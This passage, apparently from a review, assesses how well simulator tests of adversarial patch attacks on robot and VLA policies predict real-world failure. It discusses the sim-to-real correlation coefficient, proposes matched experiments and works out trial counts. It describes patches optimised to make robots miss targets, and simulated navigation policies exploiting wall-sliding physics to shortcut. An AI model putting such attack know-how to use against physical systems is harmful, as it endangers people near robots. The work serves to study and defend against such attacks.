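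A print-and-photograph test is an easy way to check whether the pattern still works with real ink and a real camera. But the patch and its surroundings are on the same flat sheet, under the same light. If the photographer holds the camera square to the page, the test leaves out the shadows and viewing angles that would affect a patch on a truck. The second test includes these conditions, but it also lacks a vehicle that acts on the detector's output.

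The paper reports consistently high success rates in the physical world, but it supports this with example pictures and gives neither a success rate nor the number of photographs. Readers can't tell how often the patch failed, or whether the researchers chose the clearest examples.

Its digital test has better controls. On one standard set of photographs, three detectors had an average precision score of 28 with the AdvAD patch and 50 with a plain white square, so the optimised pattern lowered the score by about 22 points more than the white square did. Printing both and photographing them in the same scenes would have shown how much of that difference remained in physical tests.

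### Grading the simulator

Properly matched tests would let researchers measure how well a simulator predicts physical performance in general. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) developed a method for this in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, using ordinary navigation without attacks. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, loaded the scan into a simulator called Habitat, and tested nine navigation models both in the simulated laboratory and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in the real one. The same code ran in both, apart from one line that switched between the simulator and the robot.

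Each model has a simulated score $x_i$ and a real score $y_i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all the models. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC) is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$\mathrm{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) near 1 means that models with higher scores in the simulator also tend to have higher scores on the robot. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the SRCC for success rates was only 0.18. Much of the problem came from collisions. The simulated robot could slide along a wall after hitting it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts, while the real robot stopped.

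Kadian and colleagues raised the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) to 0.844 by changing a few simulator settings. They had searched for settings that gave a high SRCC, so it might be lower for models not used in the search. With only nine models, the 95 per cent interval is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, explains that when a simulator has a low SRCC, an engineer who improves a policy in it can't predict whether the real robot will improve too, even if robots perform well on average. For attacks, a low SRCC would mean that a defence that helps in simulation might do nothing on the real machine.

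The simulated tasks also need to resemble the real ones. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an SRCC of −0.475 between real robots and a general simulated benchmark, but 0.895 when the simulation copied the real tasks and set-up. The VLA attack papers compare LIBERO results with an unrelated robot arm, which is closer to the comparison with the general benchmark.

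None of the attack studies described so far reports an SRCC across patches or policies. Shen and colleagues' stop-sign correlation covered a single attack, so it doesn't show whether a simulator can be used to distinguish strong attacks from weak ones.

The formula can also be applied to things other than policies. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) applies it across objects, using the success rate for each object in simulation and in reality. For attacks, it could be applied across different patches used against one policy, to test whether the simulator identifies the most dangerous patches. It could also be applied across different policies facing the same patch, which would test whether the simulator identifies the most vulnerable policies.

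A rough calculation from the published figures gives an SRCC of 0.48 for the four combinations of decoy and target in the Fetch experiment, but with only four data points the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.99. The simulated rates were also within 5 percentage points of each other, so the simulator predicted almost no difference between the combinations. The average severity scores of the small car's three networks give an SRCC of 0.96, but this rests on three data points, one of them at the maximum in both simulation and reality.

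A future SRCC for attacks should use net effects, meaning the failure rate under attack minus the failure rate without it. A weak policy may fail more often than a strong one with or without a patch, so failure rates under attack could correlate well between simulation and reality even if the patch did nothing. Checking the ranking separately, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does for ordinary policies, would also help, because a high correlation doesn't guarantee that every pair of policies is in the right order.

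### A test that changes only the setting

A more decisive experiment would change only whether the robot is simulated or real. Researchers could start as Kadian and colleagues did, by scanning a real workspace and running the same policy, with the same weights and image processing, in both the workspace and its simulated copy. They would then optimise patches in the copy and print them without further adjustment. In the simulator, the patches would be placed in the scene and viewed through the virtual camera, because pasting them into the image would add a second difference between the simulated and real tests.

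The team would list starting positions for the robot and the objects, and use every position in both settings. It would run the real trials in random order, so that changes in daylight or a warm motor didn't affect one condition more than another. It would use a fixed rule, like the 10-centimetre limit in the Fetch study, to decide whether each run had failed.

At each starting position, the robot would do the task with no patch, with a random pattern of the same size and with the optimised pattern. Let $F$ be the failure rate in each condition. The amount by which simulation overstates the effect of the pattern is then

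$$G = \left(F^{\text{sim}}_{\text{optimised}}-F^{\text{sim}}_{\text{random}}\right)-\left(F^{\text{real}}_{\text{optimised}}-F^{\text{real}}_{\text{random}}\right)$$

A negative $G$ would mean simulation understates the effect. The runs with no patch aren't in the formula, but they show whether the policy works equally well in both settings and how much damage a random patch does.

For VLA models, a picture of a robot arm would be a useful extra control. Fu and colleagues found that pasting one into the image, without any optimisation, raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA model from 16 to 66 per cent. Random noise raised it only to 27 per cent. Many patches optimised against these models look like parts of a robot arm, so researchers who compare them only with noise could attribute to optimisation an effect that an ordinary photograph would also have.

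A task with a simulated failure rate between about 30 and 80 per cent would avoid the ceiling that DAVE-2 hit on the small car and leave room for a difference in either direction.

As in the robot car study, the team would run the optimiser from several random starting points and test every resulting patch. If the team printed only the patch that did best in simulation, part of that patch's lead would probably be luck, so its success rate would tend to fall on the real robot even if the simulator were perfect.

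If $G$ is large, an overlay test like the one on the robot car could help show whether the loss came from printing, lighting and the camera, or from the real background images and the robot's motion.

### How many real trials

In the Fetch experiment, the rate at which the arm missed its proper target fell from 83.4 per cent in simulation to 68.3 per cent in reality. Simulated runs are cheap, so a team could run enough of them to treat the simulated rate $p_0$ as known. The number of independent real trials needed to detect a fall to $p_1$ is then approximately

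$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With $p_0=0.834$ and $p_1=0.683$, $n$ is about 55.

The Fetch study ran 30 trials for each combination of decoy and target, which gives only about 58 per cent power to detect such a fall. A team that ran just one combination would miss the fall about two times in five and might report that the attack had transferred fully. If the simulated rate also came from a small sample, the test would need about 125 runs in each setting.

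Including a random-pattern control increases the number of real trials needed. If a random pattern makes the robot fail 10 per cent of the time in both settings, the team would need about 90 real trials with each pattern to detect the same 15-point fall in the difference between the optimised and random patterns' failure rates.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they won't be if some patches are stronger than others. Fifty-five trials with one patch measure only that patch. If the team used five trials for each patch, and results for the same patch were correlated at 0.2, it would need 1.8 times as many trials, or about 100 spread over 20 patches. Wang, Han and colleagues ran 100 trials on their real arm and Lee and colleagues ran 120 in their basic tests, so a university laboratory can practically run an experiment of this size.
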